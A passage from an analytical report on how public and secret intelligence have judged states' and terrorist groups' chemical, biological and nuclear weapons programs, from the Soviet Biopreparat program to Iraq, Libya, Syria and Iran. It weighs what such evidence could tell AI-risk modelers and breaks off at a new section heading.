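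Yarhi-Milo attributes the agencies' habit to what they are good at. Armed forces live in garrisons, have to hold exercises and come in large numbers, so an agency can track them for years and build expertise. She quotes George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, as saying that the agencies were "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

She did not test who was right, because that would require knowing what the German and Soviet leaders really intended. Still, neither method did well in these cases. Chamberlain trusted Hitler, who was lying to him, and war came more than two years before the chiefs of staff thought Germany would be ready. Her cases also concern the armies of great powers, and secret weapons programs give both leaders and analysts much less evidence.

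She found that analysts of the Soviet Union sometimes assumed certain intentions when they estimated its future forces, then used those estimates as evidence of its intentions. An AI company using Singer's formula could make a similar mistake. If it received a classified judgment that some state had "high intent", that judgment might rest mostly on the state's capability, and multiplying the two would count the same evidence twice. It would also help to know which agency wrote the judgment. Nye said that in about eight cases out of ten the State Department's analysts were the optimists, the Pentagon's were the pessimists and the CIA's were in between.

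### Actors who announce what they want

A terrorist group's intent can be easier to see than its capability. In 1998 Osama bin Laden publicly called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, while outsiders knew little about what al-Qaeda had. Threats bring a group attention and perhaps recruits, and it has no embassies or treaty commitments to protect. It has more reason to hide its capability, which may be embarrassingly small, and a few people in a rented house leave fewer traces than a state factory.

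Some groups conceal their weapons programs, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did before releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Others may announce an ambition they have no plan to pursue, since making a threat takes little effort. Knowing a group's general ambition also tells analysts little about a particular plot. Treverton observes that terrorists adapt to gaps in their targets' defenses, as the September 11 hijackers did with aviation security. A group's choice of weapon may therefore depend on what AI turns out to make easy, which its leaders may not know yet.

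In Singer's terms, such a group combines high intent with very low capability, so any capability it gains from AI matters a good deal. An estimator can often learn the group's intent from its own statements, and needs secret sources mainly to find out how much progress the group has made.

### Do secret sources reveal intent better?

Clandestine sources probably do help reveal the intentions of closed states, provided there is a decision to find. Nye suggested, as an illustration, that they might supply 90 percent of the answer on North Korea, but 10 percent on subjects such as the environment or AIDS. He also compared clandestine reports to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and open sources to the picture on the box.

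Britain in the 1930s is a good test because officials had both public and secret sources on Hitler's intentions. By mid-1934 Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded that Hitler was determined to overturn the existing order in Eastern Europe soon. He drew on Hitler's writings and on German speeches, broadcasts and teaching, all of them public. In the winter of 1938–39, intelligence reports that Hitler was considering an attack on the West reached the Cabinet and shook most ministers' belief that his aims were limited. But until German troops marched into Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Chamberlain preferred the optimism of his ambassador in Berlin, who trusted Hitler's personal assurances.

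In that case public sources gave the earlier warning, secret sources added that Britain itself might be a target, and personal access to Hitler did the most harm. But Vansittart already distrusted Germany, which made him quicker to read the evidence as hostile, as Yarhi-Milo argues and Jervis's work would suggest. His method might have misled him about a less dangerous government.

A lone individual has no ministry for spies to infiltrate and may publish nothing in advance. Evidence of intent is more likely to be in private messages, search histories and chatbot conversations, which relatives, police and technology companies are better placed to see than an intelligence agency. Most of it is private but not classified, so a security clearance would not give an estimator access to it.

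## What does public evidence show about states' chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs?

Governments publish far more about other states' weapons programs than about individuals who might want a weapon. The U.S. State Department reports to Congress each year on which countries are breaking their arms control agreements. Its *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers events in 2024. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) includes a short chapter on weapons of mass destruction, with information up to March 14, 2026.

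The State Department uses "violation" when it has decided that a country broke its obligations, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law are uncertain. It relies on evidence from the intelligence agencies and puts some findings only in secret annexes, so a country's absence from the public report doesn't show that the country is complying.

### What inspectors can see

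Outsiders know more about nuclear programs than about chemical or biological ones, because a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium and inspectors can measure both. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the declarations with what they find. At the end of 2024, they were still asking Iran about roughly 30 kilograms of natural uranium from laboratory experiments in 1995–2000 that its records could not explain. They had also found processed uranium particles at two places Iran never declared, where they suspect nuclear work took place around 2003.

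IAEA inspectors can only check what a state lets them see. Iran barred several inspectors in 2023, and North Korea admits none. Inspectors' records of nuclear material also can't show what a leader will do with it.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also starts from declarations. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention report their stockpiles and relevant chemical plants, and inspectors visit the declared sites. This works well when a government cooperates. For example, inspectors verified that the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023. The method is much weaker when a government leaves something out. Russia and China both filed their 2025 declarations on time (OPCW, 2026), but that is little evidence that the declarations were complete. If chemical weapons are used, however, inspectors can look for evidence by testing injured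 people and residues.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to exchange yearly accounts of their relevant laboratories and past programs, but only about 60 percent did so in 2024. No organization is responsible for checking these accounts or inspecting for biological weapons, so outsiders rely on satellite images, scientific papers, procurement records and people willing to disclose what they know.

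### Russia

The State Department says flatly that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It says Russia absorbed the Soviet program instead of dismantling it and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military objectives. As evidence, it cites Russia's incomplete declarations, a law against disclosing facts about the Soviet program, and multimillion-dollar renovations at the military's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiev Posad, near Moscow.

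President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992, and scientists from its civilian branch have described their work, some of them after defecting. Much less is publicly known about the military branch. Foreign inspectors toured former weapons laboratories after the Cold War but never got into Sergiev Posad or two other military sites, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* reports that the Soviet military had experimented at Sergiev Posad with the viruses that cause smallpox and Ebola.

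In October 2024 The Washington Post published an analysis of commercial satellite images of the Sergiev Posad site, which showed ten new buildings under construction with more than 250,000 square feet of space. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images show unusual expansion at closed Soviet biolaboratory near Sergiev Posad* lists the features experts identified: unusually large air-handling equipment on four buildings, what looked like a small independent power plant, a tunnel connecting it to the laboratory, and rooms laid out in compartments. A laboratory for the most dangerous pathogens needs controlled air and uninterrupted power, so these features add to the case that Russia was building one.

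None of the pictures shows whether the laboratory is for defense or for weapons. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* treats this question as critical but very hard to answer in practice. In April 2024 the institute's commander, Sergei Borisevich, openly described the site as the backbone of the country's biological defense. His description fits the pictures as well as a weapons purpose would, but it is hard to reconcile with Russia's official declarations that it has nothing new to report.

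Pictures from inside don't settle the question either. Russian footage of a visit by Sergei Shoigu, a senior security official and former defense minister, showed an airlock, according to the news site The Geopost. But the Russian virologist Sergei Netyosov has explained that everyone now builds such laboratories as a sealed building within a building.

A second site came to light in 2026, a closed research center on an island in a reservoir northwest of Moscow. In *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, RFE/RL (2026), a broadcaster that the US government funds, found that Russia had built the center between 2021 and 2025 and that its head, Vladimir Maksimov, was a military man from the 48th institute, which is accused of developing biological weapons. Ukrainian military intelligence alleges that Vladimir Putin ordered the center built for Russia's defense and that missile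 crews protect it from air attack, Euromaidan Press reports. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has good reason to publicize the most alarming interpretation. Maksimov's career is better evidence, but it shows only that the two institutions are connected, not what either one makes.

The evidence on chemical weapons is much stronger. The U.S. Intelligence Community says, without qualifying either claim with "probably," that Russian intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018 and that the Russian military has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. The chemicals used at the front have often been riot control agents such as tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use but forbids in war. *U.S. Reports on Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Kuramitsu, 2024) says the State Department had found that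 Russia repeatedly used them along the front lines, in violation of the treaty. In 2024 OPCW laboratories confirmed a riot control agent in samples from a Ukrainian trench, though the inspectors had no mandate to determine who had used it.

Russia is publicly known to have the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but the location of some of its warheads may be secret. Russia says it has deployed nuclear weapons in Belarus. The Federation of American Scientists' *Depot In Belarus Shows New Upgrades Possibly For Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage* describes a leaked CIA report of a Russian officer inspecting a depot there in February 2023, and later images that show four layers of fencing and a covered, guarded entrance. The leaked report suggested where to look and what the fences might be for, but neither it nor the images establish that warheads have arrived.

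### North Korea

North Korea publicizes its nuclear weapons. It has tested six, most recently in September 2017. It also publicized visits by its leader, Kim Jong Un, to two plants that enrich uranium, in September 2024 and the following January. IAEA inspectors monitor the rest of the program from outside the country. They reported that the small reactor at Yongbyon was shut down from mid-August to mid-October 2024, long enough to refuel it. The State Department considers this consistent with continued production of material for weapons. Outsiders find it hard to tell how a second reactor is running and therefore how much plutonium it could produce. The State Department also judges that North Korea's test site is ready for a seventh nuclear test whenever its leaders decide to hold one.

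Public evidence on North Korea has become scarcer. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations expert group that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The United States and ten other states set up a replacement, but it lacks the UN's authority.

On biological weapons, the State Department is as definite about North Korea as it is about Russia. It says the country has a "dedicated, national-level offensive" program and can produce biological agents for military purposes. Its public evidence is thin. North Korean scientists have reported using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, the country has biotechnology plants that could support a weapons program, and its last declaration, filed in 1990, was empty. All of this would also be true of a secretive country with an ordinary biotechnology industry. The department's confidence presumably comes from unpublished intelligence. According to the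 Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*, North Korea's ruling party newspaper responded to an earlier accusation, in 2005, by saying that the country did not have a "single biological weapon".

The U.S. Intelligence Community is more cautious, saying that China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability" to produce and use traditional biological pathogens and toxins. On the official scale, "probably" leaves real room for doubt. A year earlier, the State Department left out that qualifier for North Korea and Russia, with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. The difference could reflect new evidence, different drafters, or the use of one "probably" to cover three countries and several abilities.

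The agencies say that all three countries have pursued pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases, but they describe only North Korea's pursuit in the present tense. This difference matters for estimates of pandemic risk.

### China

The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with production at two sites, and that China reportedly made weapons from several agents, including those that cause anthrax and plague. The department does not say that China has a program today, but it says that Chinese military medical institutions did research on toxins and biotechnology in 2024 that could have weapons uses, and that this "raises concern".

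China says it has never had a biological weapons program. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China has consistently stood for the complete prohibition of such weapons. The US State Department says it lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed its old program, as the treaty requires. China's denial makes this part of the American complaint impossible to resolve, because China cannot document the destruction of something it says never existed.

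The U.S. Intelligence Community goes further than the State Department, saying that China "probably possesses" chemical or biological capabilities that threaten American forces and civilians. It uses one abbreviation for both kinds of weapon, so readers can't tell which it means. The agencies also say that China is modernizing, diversifying and expanding its nuclear forces, and there is little dispute about that direction.

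### Iran and Syria

By late October 2024 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 5,807 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 182 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. The State Department saw no credible peaceful purpose for the highly enriched uranium, but it assessed that Iran had not made a nuclear weapon in 2024. Iran maintained that it had declared all of its nuclear material and activities.

Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. A 12-day war in 2025 devastated Iran's nuclear facilities, and a further American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, had begun by March 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community describes Iran's programs as they stood before that campaign and says only that it is monitoring developments since. Bombing can reduce what outsiders know, because it scatters the people and material that inspectors had been tracking.

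The State Department says that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and that Iran could turn legitimate research into a capability to make lethal agents if its leaders demanded it. The department also says it does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open. Even a government with secret sources is therefore uncertain about the intention behind the capability it describes.

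*U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that the State Department found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2021. In 2026, U.S. intelligence agencies still described Iran as non-compliant before the latest campaign.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Membership and inspections did not prevent the attack, but they helped establish who was responsible. Chemical attacks have also occurred outside Syria, and Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, notes that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, the year countries began signing the treaty.

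After an airstrike destroyed a building at al-Kibar, Syria, in 2007, the IAEA found particles of processed uranium there and concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Inspectors did not sample two possibly related sites until June 2024, six months before Bashar al-Assad fell from power.

### How far to trust the official lists

Comparing old and new compliance reports is one way to check them. The 2005 edition named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons.

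| State | Official US finding on biological weapons, 2005 | Official US finding, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive program | Maintains an offensive program |
| North Korea | Violates the treaty; probably able to make militarily useful quantities within weeks of a decision | Has a dedicated, national-level offensive program |
| China | Maintains some elements of an offensive capability | Did research that raises concern; fate of its old program unknown |
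| Iran | Has an offensive program | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research |
| Syria | Possesses or pursues biological weapons | No finding |
| Cuba | Officials disagree | No finding |

Cuba shows that policymakers and intelligence agencies can read the same reports and disagree about whether a state has a weapons program. *US Changes Position on Cuba's Weapons* (Regan, 2005) recalls that in 2002 John Bolton, then the State Department official in charge of arms control, said Cuba had biological weapons capabilities and was sharing them with "rogue nations". By 2005 policymakers still believed Cuba had at least a limited research effort, but the intelligence agencies had unanimously concluded that it was unclear whether Cuba had an offensive effort or had ever had one. Everyone agreed that Cuba had the technical ability for such an effort, because it had an impressive biotechnology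 industry.

The number of countries in the public biological chapter also changed, from six in 2005 to one in 2018 and four in 2025, and the 2025 edition firmly attributed a program to only two of those four. The programs themselves seem unlikely to have appeared and disappeared at that rate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) found that the 2018 edition had covered only Russia and that the 2019 edition brought other countries back. The 2019 finding on Russia was more cautious than today's, but by 2021 the State Department said outright that Russia "maintains an offensive" program, a sentence that members of the U.S. Congress quoted in a bill.

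Some changes in the State Department's assessments may be improvements. The department may have learned that Iran scaled back its work, or it may have become more careful about evidence after wrongly declaring in June 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons. Readers without the secret annexes can't tell which.

The accused governments say that the evidence is missing. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Russia denies any stockpile or illegal development, and in 2005 it complained that Washington had not published "concrete facts". In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* objected that the 2020 edition of the State Department's report accused other countries while offering little evidence. From the opposite political direction, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* argued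 that the 2012 edition reflected the Obama administration's policy preferences, and accused the U.S. government of a long history of tolerating Russian violations. Heritage recommended the 2005 edition, about three times as long, as a sound standard, but that edition contained the split over Cuba, so its greater length did not necessarily make it more reliable.

RFE/RL noted in 2005 that the reports also leave out the nuclear programs of India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so cannot violate it. The State Department does assess the United States, and found it in full compliance in 2024. A complete list of weapons programs would have to draw on other sources as well. For example, the Arms Control Association, in *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, cites strong evidence that Egypt used chemical weapons in Yemen in the 1960s, but says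 it is unclear whether Egypt has any now.

### What a risk modeler can use

The public record establishes that several programs exist. A modeler can treat the Russian and North Korean nuclear arsenals as certain, and Russia's chemical weapons as nearly so. Biological weapons programs in Russia and North Korea warrant a high probability because the official finding is firm and, in Russia's case, the government has admitted to an earlier program and there is a large new laboratory complex. The biological estimates for China and Iran warrant wide ranges. The State Department's assessments have shifted, which is a reason to avoid too much precision in any of the biological figures.

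Public evidence sometimes shows a program's scale too. Inspectors can report Iran's uranium stock to a tenth of a kilogram when they have access, and analysts can measure the floor space at Sergiev Posad from satellite images. But floor space doesn't show how much of an agent a laboratory makes, or whether it makes any.

The U.S. Intelligence Community says that most states with chemical or biological programs developed them for tactical purposes, such as targeted killings and special military operations, though some have kept or expanded larger capabilities for the battlefield. The attempt rate therefore depends on which uses count as attempts. It is at least several hundred a year if every Russian chemical attack in Ukraine counts, but about one every four years if only the Novichok attacks do. Neither figure measures how often a state would try to kill a million people. AI would also add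 very little to the tear gas attacks in Ukraine, because the soldiers already know how to carry them out.

The agencies judge that Russia will probably keep to the norm against large-scale use unless its conflict with Ukraine shifts significantly. They say that North Korea "may" use chemical weapons in a war or a clandestine attack, but "may" is not a term on the official probability scale.

The most important gap in the public evidence, for estimating AI's contribution, is what each program still lacks. In the illustrative calculation above, AI added nine times as much risk for a state that had barely started as for one with a working weapon, but public findings rarely show where between the two a program falls. The State Department says that China is probably unable to make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation, and that North Korea keeps improving its capabilities by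 acquiring biological equipment and materials and by working with foreign scientists. These remarks hint that equipment may be holding the programs back, in which case a chatbot's advice would help them less than new machines would. But both remarks concern biotechnology in general. The department doesn't name any agent that North Korea has produced, or say whether its products keep in storage, how reliably they work, or which step its scientists can't yet manage.

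## How good has secret intelligence on such programs been?

Hersman and Nelson's case for sharing governments' secret files with AI companies partly depends on the assumption that those files contain these missing details. Outsiders can test that assumption in cases where the government running a program fell, opened its sites or lost a senior scientist to defection, by comparing what intelligence agencies believed with what was there.

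The fullest comparison is in the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush set up the commission, led by federal judge Laurence Silberman and former senator Charles Robb, after American forces failed to find the weapons he had gone to war over in Iraq. Its members could read secret files and studied Libya and Afghanistan as well as Iraq.

### The Soviet Union

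In 1969 the CIA judged that Soviet commanders were skeptical of biological weapons, had some ability to retaliate with them, and would have strong political reasons not to use them first. President Nixon relied partly on this analysis when he gave up the American program that November. Two years later, Soviet leaders ordered a large new program. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that also made medicines and veterinary products.

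Smithson (2025), who has interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole Soviet bioweapons program had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. In the 1980s, American analysts attributed at least seven military sites to the program. They correctly suspected genetic engineering and worked out which committee was in charge, but they greatly underestimated the program's size. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said the estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they so often went beyond the evidence.

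American analysts studying the Soviet biological weapons program had overhead photographs, scientific papers, intercepted messages and a few informants. The photographs were hard to read, partly because analysts expected a Soviet site to look like an American one. In 1965 they declined to label Vozrozhdeniye Island, the actual Soviet test site, as a biological one, partly because its test grids were small compared with American ones. Informants helped more. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Within a year the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had accounts from four Soviet sources that contradicted the official story of contaminated meat. The DIA was right about the accident but later put the leak at 10 kilograms, while Smithson puts it at about 100 grams.

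In *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis, who had worked on biological weapons for British defense intelligence, blames a loss of interest. He recalls that Western governments closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the American program ended and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Officials also believed that a country with nuclear weapons would have no use for biological ones.

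Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, disproved that belief when he defected to Britain in October 1989. Ken Alibek, the organization's former deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992. He revealed that Soviet war plans included biological attacks on American cities, so the agencies had misjudged intent as well as scale. One of the scientists who questioned him dismissed his account of engineered pathogens as "sheer fantasy". The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated the program's production capacity, though Western visitors later found that some of the factories could produce enormous amounts. Serguei Popov, another Soviet scientist, said American intelligence officials didn't question him until eight years after he arrived.

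### Iraq before the 1991 war

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies knew that Iraq was developing biological weapons. According to the WMD Commission, they thought it might have made up to 1,000 liters of agent. Iraq later admitted to 30,165 liters, and to having armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads. (Davis gives much larger volumes, measured before the Iraqis concentrated the agents.)

The American-led coalition wanted to destroy Iraq's biological weapons program, so its bombing targets show what the agencies thought they knew. Smithson compared the targets with the sites that UN inspectors later identified. The agencies had correctly identified two sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji. Aircraft also hit Al Muthanna, but only because it made chemical weapons, as the agencies had missed its biological work. The coalition did not bomb Al Hakam, a factory built for biological agents that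 stood alone in the desert behind heavy security, or Al Daura, a vaccine plant with little visible security. The agencies wrongly listed two other sites as producing agents, and coalition aircraft also destroyed a baby milk factory that had no part in the program. They bombed 19 storage bunkers but missed the places where Iraq had hidden its filled weapons.

Some experts who had seen the prewar intelligence were not surprised. They told Smithson that it was based "more on probabilities than evidence". Iraq did not admit making the weapons until 1995, after UN inspectors confronted it with import records and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the program, defected.

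### Iraq in 2002

After that experience, analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons and that most elements of its program were larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and found no evidence of weapons research for military purposes after 1996. Koblentz (2009) writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity was wrong.

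Much of the case that Iraq had biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He had told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile laboratories, which would explain why inspectors had found nothing. The Germans passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency but would not let American officers question him. The agency sent out almost 100 reports of his claims between January 2000 and September 2001.

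The wording became firmer as Curveball's claims moved up through the government. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced agents, and added that they couldn't confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA director, told senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units, though Curveball was still the main source for the claim.

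According to the WMD Commission, the DIA's human intelligence service never tried to check whether Curveball was honest. It saw itself as a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge the reports. As the analysts found, his descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, but that showed only that he understood the equipment. Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to support him. The DIA had already warned that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in 2003.

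There had been warnings about Curveball too. A Pentagon official who met him in May 2000 thought he had a hangover and noticed that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it still believed much of what he said. Satellite images contradicted his description of one site. The CIA shared the early reports of his erratic behavior with its own analysts, but not with those at other agencies. It formally withdrew his information in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

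The nuclear part of the estimate was also wrong. Iraq had bought aluminum tubes for rockets, but most agencies concluded they were for uranium centrifuges. When Iraq said they were for rockets, some analysts treated the explanation as a cover story and therefore as more evidence of a weapons program. Documents describing a uranium purchase in Niger were crude forgeries that IAEA inspectors recognized as soon as they saw them. The CIA had not tried to authenticate the documents in the months before the president mentioned African uranium in a speech to Congress.

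Britain made similar mistakes. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Stinson, 2004) reports that a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found "serious flaws" in the British intelligence. According to RFE/RL's summary of the findings, some of it came from untried agents, and the government left its analysts' warnings out of the dossier it published. Butler also said that the dossier should not have included the claim, which had a single uncorroborated source, that Iraq could launch some of its weapons within 45 minutes. But in extracts that The Independent printed, his committee rejected the idea that intelligence from one source is always suspect. The agencies' mistake was presenting such reports as firmer than they were.

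People still disagree about how much political pressure contributed to the errors on Iraq. The WMD Commission found no sign that agencies had distorted the evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that, without a fuller account, nobody could tell whether pressure from the White House had caused the errors. The commission's own report gives some reason to doubt its finding, because an Energy Department analyst who denied any pressure also admitted that his department hadn't wanted to say, just before a war, that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear program.

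### Groups that few people were watching

The agencies' main failure with the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose weapons effort the next section describes, was failing to consider it, rather than misjudging its weapons. Most people outside Japan first heard of Aum after its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). American intelligence agencies had not been following the sect either.

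Japanese police had more evidence. The subcommittee's staff traced the sect's murders, kidnappings and burglaries back almost to its legal registration. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto, and police at first suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning. Later that year they found chemical traces of sarin near an Aum compound, and a newspaper published the finding on January 1, 1995. Police were preparing to raid the sect when its members attacked the subway. By then they had good evidence of the sect's capability but had not established that it was about to attack.

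American agencies were watching al-Qaeda, but in 2001 they underestimated its biological work. They thought it had probably obtained a small amount of one dangerous biological agent. According to the WMD Commission, documents that American forces captured in Afghanistan revealed an organized program that had run at several sites for two years before September 11. A CIA counterterrorism official said, "We just missed it because we did not have the data."

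The agencies were right that al-Qaeda had no nuclear device and little ability to cause mass casualties. But the commission found that analysts had reached the nuclear judgment without any hard data, so its accuracy is little evidence that their methods were sound. A year later the same agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had biological weapons.

### Libya, Syria and Iran

The agencies did much better when they could follow nuclear equipment. A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, ran a private network that sold centrifuges and a bomb design. American and British agencies penetrated the network and by 2000 knew it was supplying Libya. In October 2003 they arranged to divert the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Qaddafi, who was already seeking better relations with the West, gave up his nuclear and chemical programs that December.

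Libya's disclosures let inspectors check the estimates. The WMD Commission found that the agencies had been largely right about what nuclear equipment Libya had bought, and even about who worked on the program, but had greatly overestimated what Libya could do with the equipment. In 2001 they judged that Libya could have a bomb as early as 2007, though in 1999 they had said 2015. The disclosures showed that 2007 was unrealistic. Analysts had treated buying the parts as nearly the same as being able to make them work.

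The agencies were right that Libya had made mustard agent but overestimated the amount. They thought it had made up to about 100 metric tons, and Libya declared about 24. After Qaddafi fell in 2011, the new government declared a further, smaller stock that he had hidden. Most analysts believed that Libya had at least a small biological weapons research effort, but inspectors found no evidence of one. One Libyan official said the program had never got beyond planning.

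In Syria, American analysts had spotted an odd building at al-Kibar but couldn't tell what it was. In spring 2007 Israel showed Washington photographs taken inside it, and analysts became highly confident that it was a nuclear reactor. They had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they couldn't find the other plants it would need to turn the reactor's fuel into a bomb. Israel destroyed the building that September. IAEA inspectors later supported the judgment that it was a reactor, but the agencies had reached that judgment only about six years after construction began.

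American, British and French intelligence agencies found Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow early, before it had enriched any uranium. Iran was building it inside a mountain near the city of Qom, for about 3,000 centrifuges, which is too few to supply a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. The agencies had been watching the site before Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009. Four days after Iran's disclosure, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France announced what they knew.

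Two years earlier, in a 2007 estimate, American agencies had made a much more controversial judgment about Iran's intentions. In 2005 they had said with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In the 2007 estimate, they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, and said they did not know whether it currently intended to develop a weapon. Critics pointed to a footnote that limited "weapons program" to work on the weapon itself and secret enrichment. Iran was still enriching uranium openly, and producing the material is usually the hardest part of making a bomb.

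The estimate's main finding has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterward, but it found no credible signs of any after 2009. The agencies' judgment that Iran had probably not restarted secret enrichment work by mid-2007 looks weaker, because the IAEA later said that satellite images showed construction at Fordow resuming in 2006.

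In Nye's terms, the halt was a secret, but whether Iran's leaders would later change their minds was a mystery, and the agencies admitted they didn't know.

### Nuclear and biological, facilities and plans

| Case | Judgment of capability | Judgment of intent | What exposed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program, to 1989 | Far too low | Wrong about plans for use | Defectors |
| Iraqi biological program, 1991 | Output too low, main factory missed | Right that Iraq wanted the weapons | Inspectors and a defector |
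| Aum Shinrikyo, 1995 | None outside Japan | None outside Japan | The attack |
| Al-Qaeda biological program, 2001 | Too low | Interest known, ambition underestimated | Captured documents |
| Iraqi biological program, 2002 | Wrong, no weapons existed | Wrong about active work | Invasion |
| Libyan nuclear program, 2003 | Equipment right, progress too high | Right | Libya's disclosure |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Right, but late | Low confidence | Photographs and inspectors |
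| Fordow, 2009 | Right | Inferred from the plant's size | Iran and Western leaders |
| Iranian weapons work, 2007 | Partly right | Halt right, future unknown | IAEA inquiry |

Libya allows the fairest comparison between types of weapon, because the same agencies were studying the same secretive government in the same years. They did best on the nuclear program and worst on the biological one. The WMD Commission explains that chemical and biological plants have few features visible in images. Analysts can also consult thousands of Americans who operate nuclear facilities, but by 2005 the United States had not run an offensive biological program for 35 years.

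Nuclear intelligence has failed badly as well. The agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002. Their successes in Libya, Syria and Iran came when they had a supply network to follow or a building to watch. They had neither in Iraq in 2002, and they seldom have either for biological programs. Even so, Koblentz thinks American intelligence on the Soviet biological program and on Iraq's before 1991 was better than commonly understood, and the agencies did know that both existed.

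Putting all these weapons in one category hides the difference. Lord Butler made a similar point when he presented his review. He said that the term "weapons of mass destruction" caused much confusion and that his committee had tried to name each kind of weapon instead (text published by the Acronym Institute).

The agencies did better on facilities than on plans in the nuclear cases, but in biology they often missed the facilities too. They were not always wrong about plans. Some political analysts saw from Qaddafi's efforts to improve relations with the West, many of them public, that giving up the weapons would be a natural next step. They hesitated to predict it because secret reports showed that Libya was still buying parts.

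### The successes that stay secret

Intelligence officials often say that the public hears about their failures while many of their successes stay secret. Fordow supports this somewhat, because the agencies kept their knowledge of the plant secret for a long time, and if Western leaders had stopped it through quiet pressure, the public might never have learned of it.

One partial test is to look only at countries that opened up for reasons the agencies did not control. The Soviet collapse and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq exposed accurate estimates as well as bad ones. In all three places the agencies had been seriously wrong about biological weapons, underestimating some programs and overestimating others. But three cases are few, and Iraq was more likely than the others to reveal an error, since the United States invaded partly because it believed the false estimate.

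The WMD Commission, which had read the secret record, praised the agencies' work on Libya and on Khan. But it told the president that they knew "disturbingly little" about the weapons programs of many dangerous adversaries, and even less about their intentions. A CIA official told the commission that the agency knew no more about the biological threat than it had five years earlier. The commission could judge only a selection of cases, and its findings are now two decades old.

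Intelligence failures can stay secret too. Nobody could count Biopreparat as one for about sixteen years, until Pasechnik defected. If a government is hiding a similar program today, neither the public nor the agencies can count it. Historians will be able to check more as governments declassify old files, but the files kept secret to protect sources may include some of the best successes.

### What a modeler with full access would have estimated

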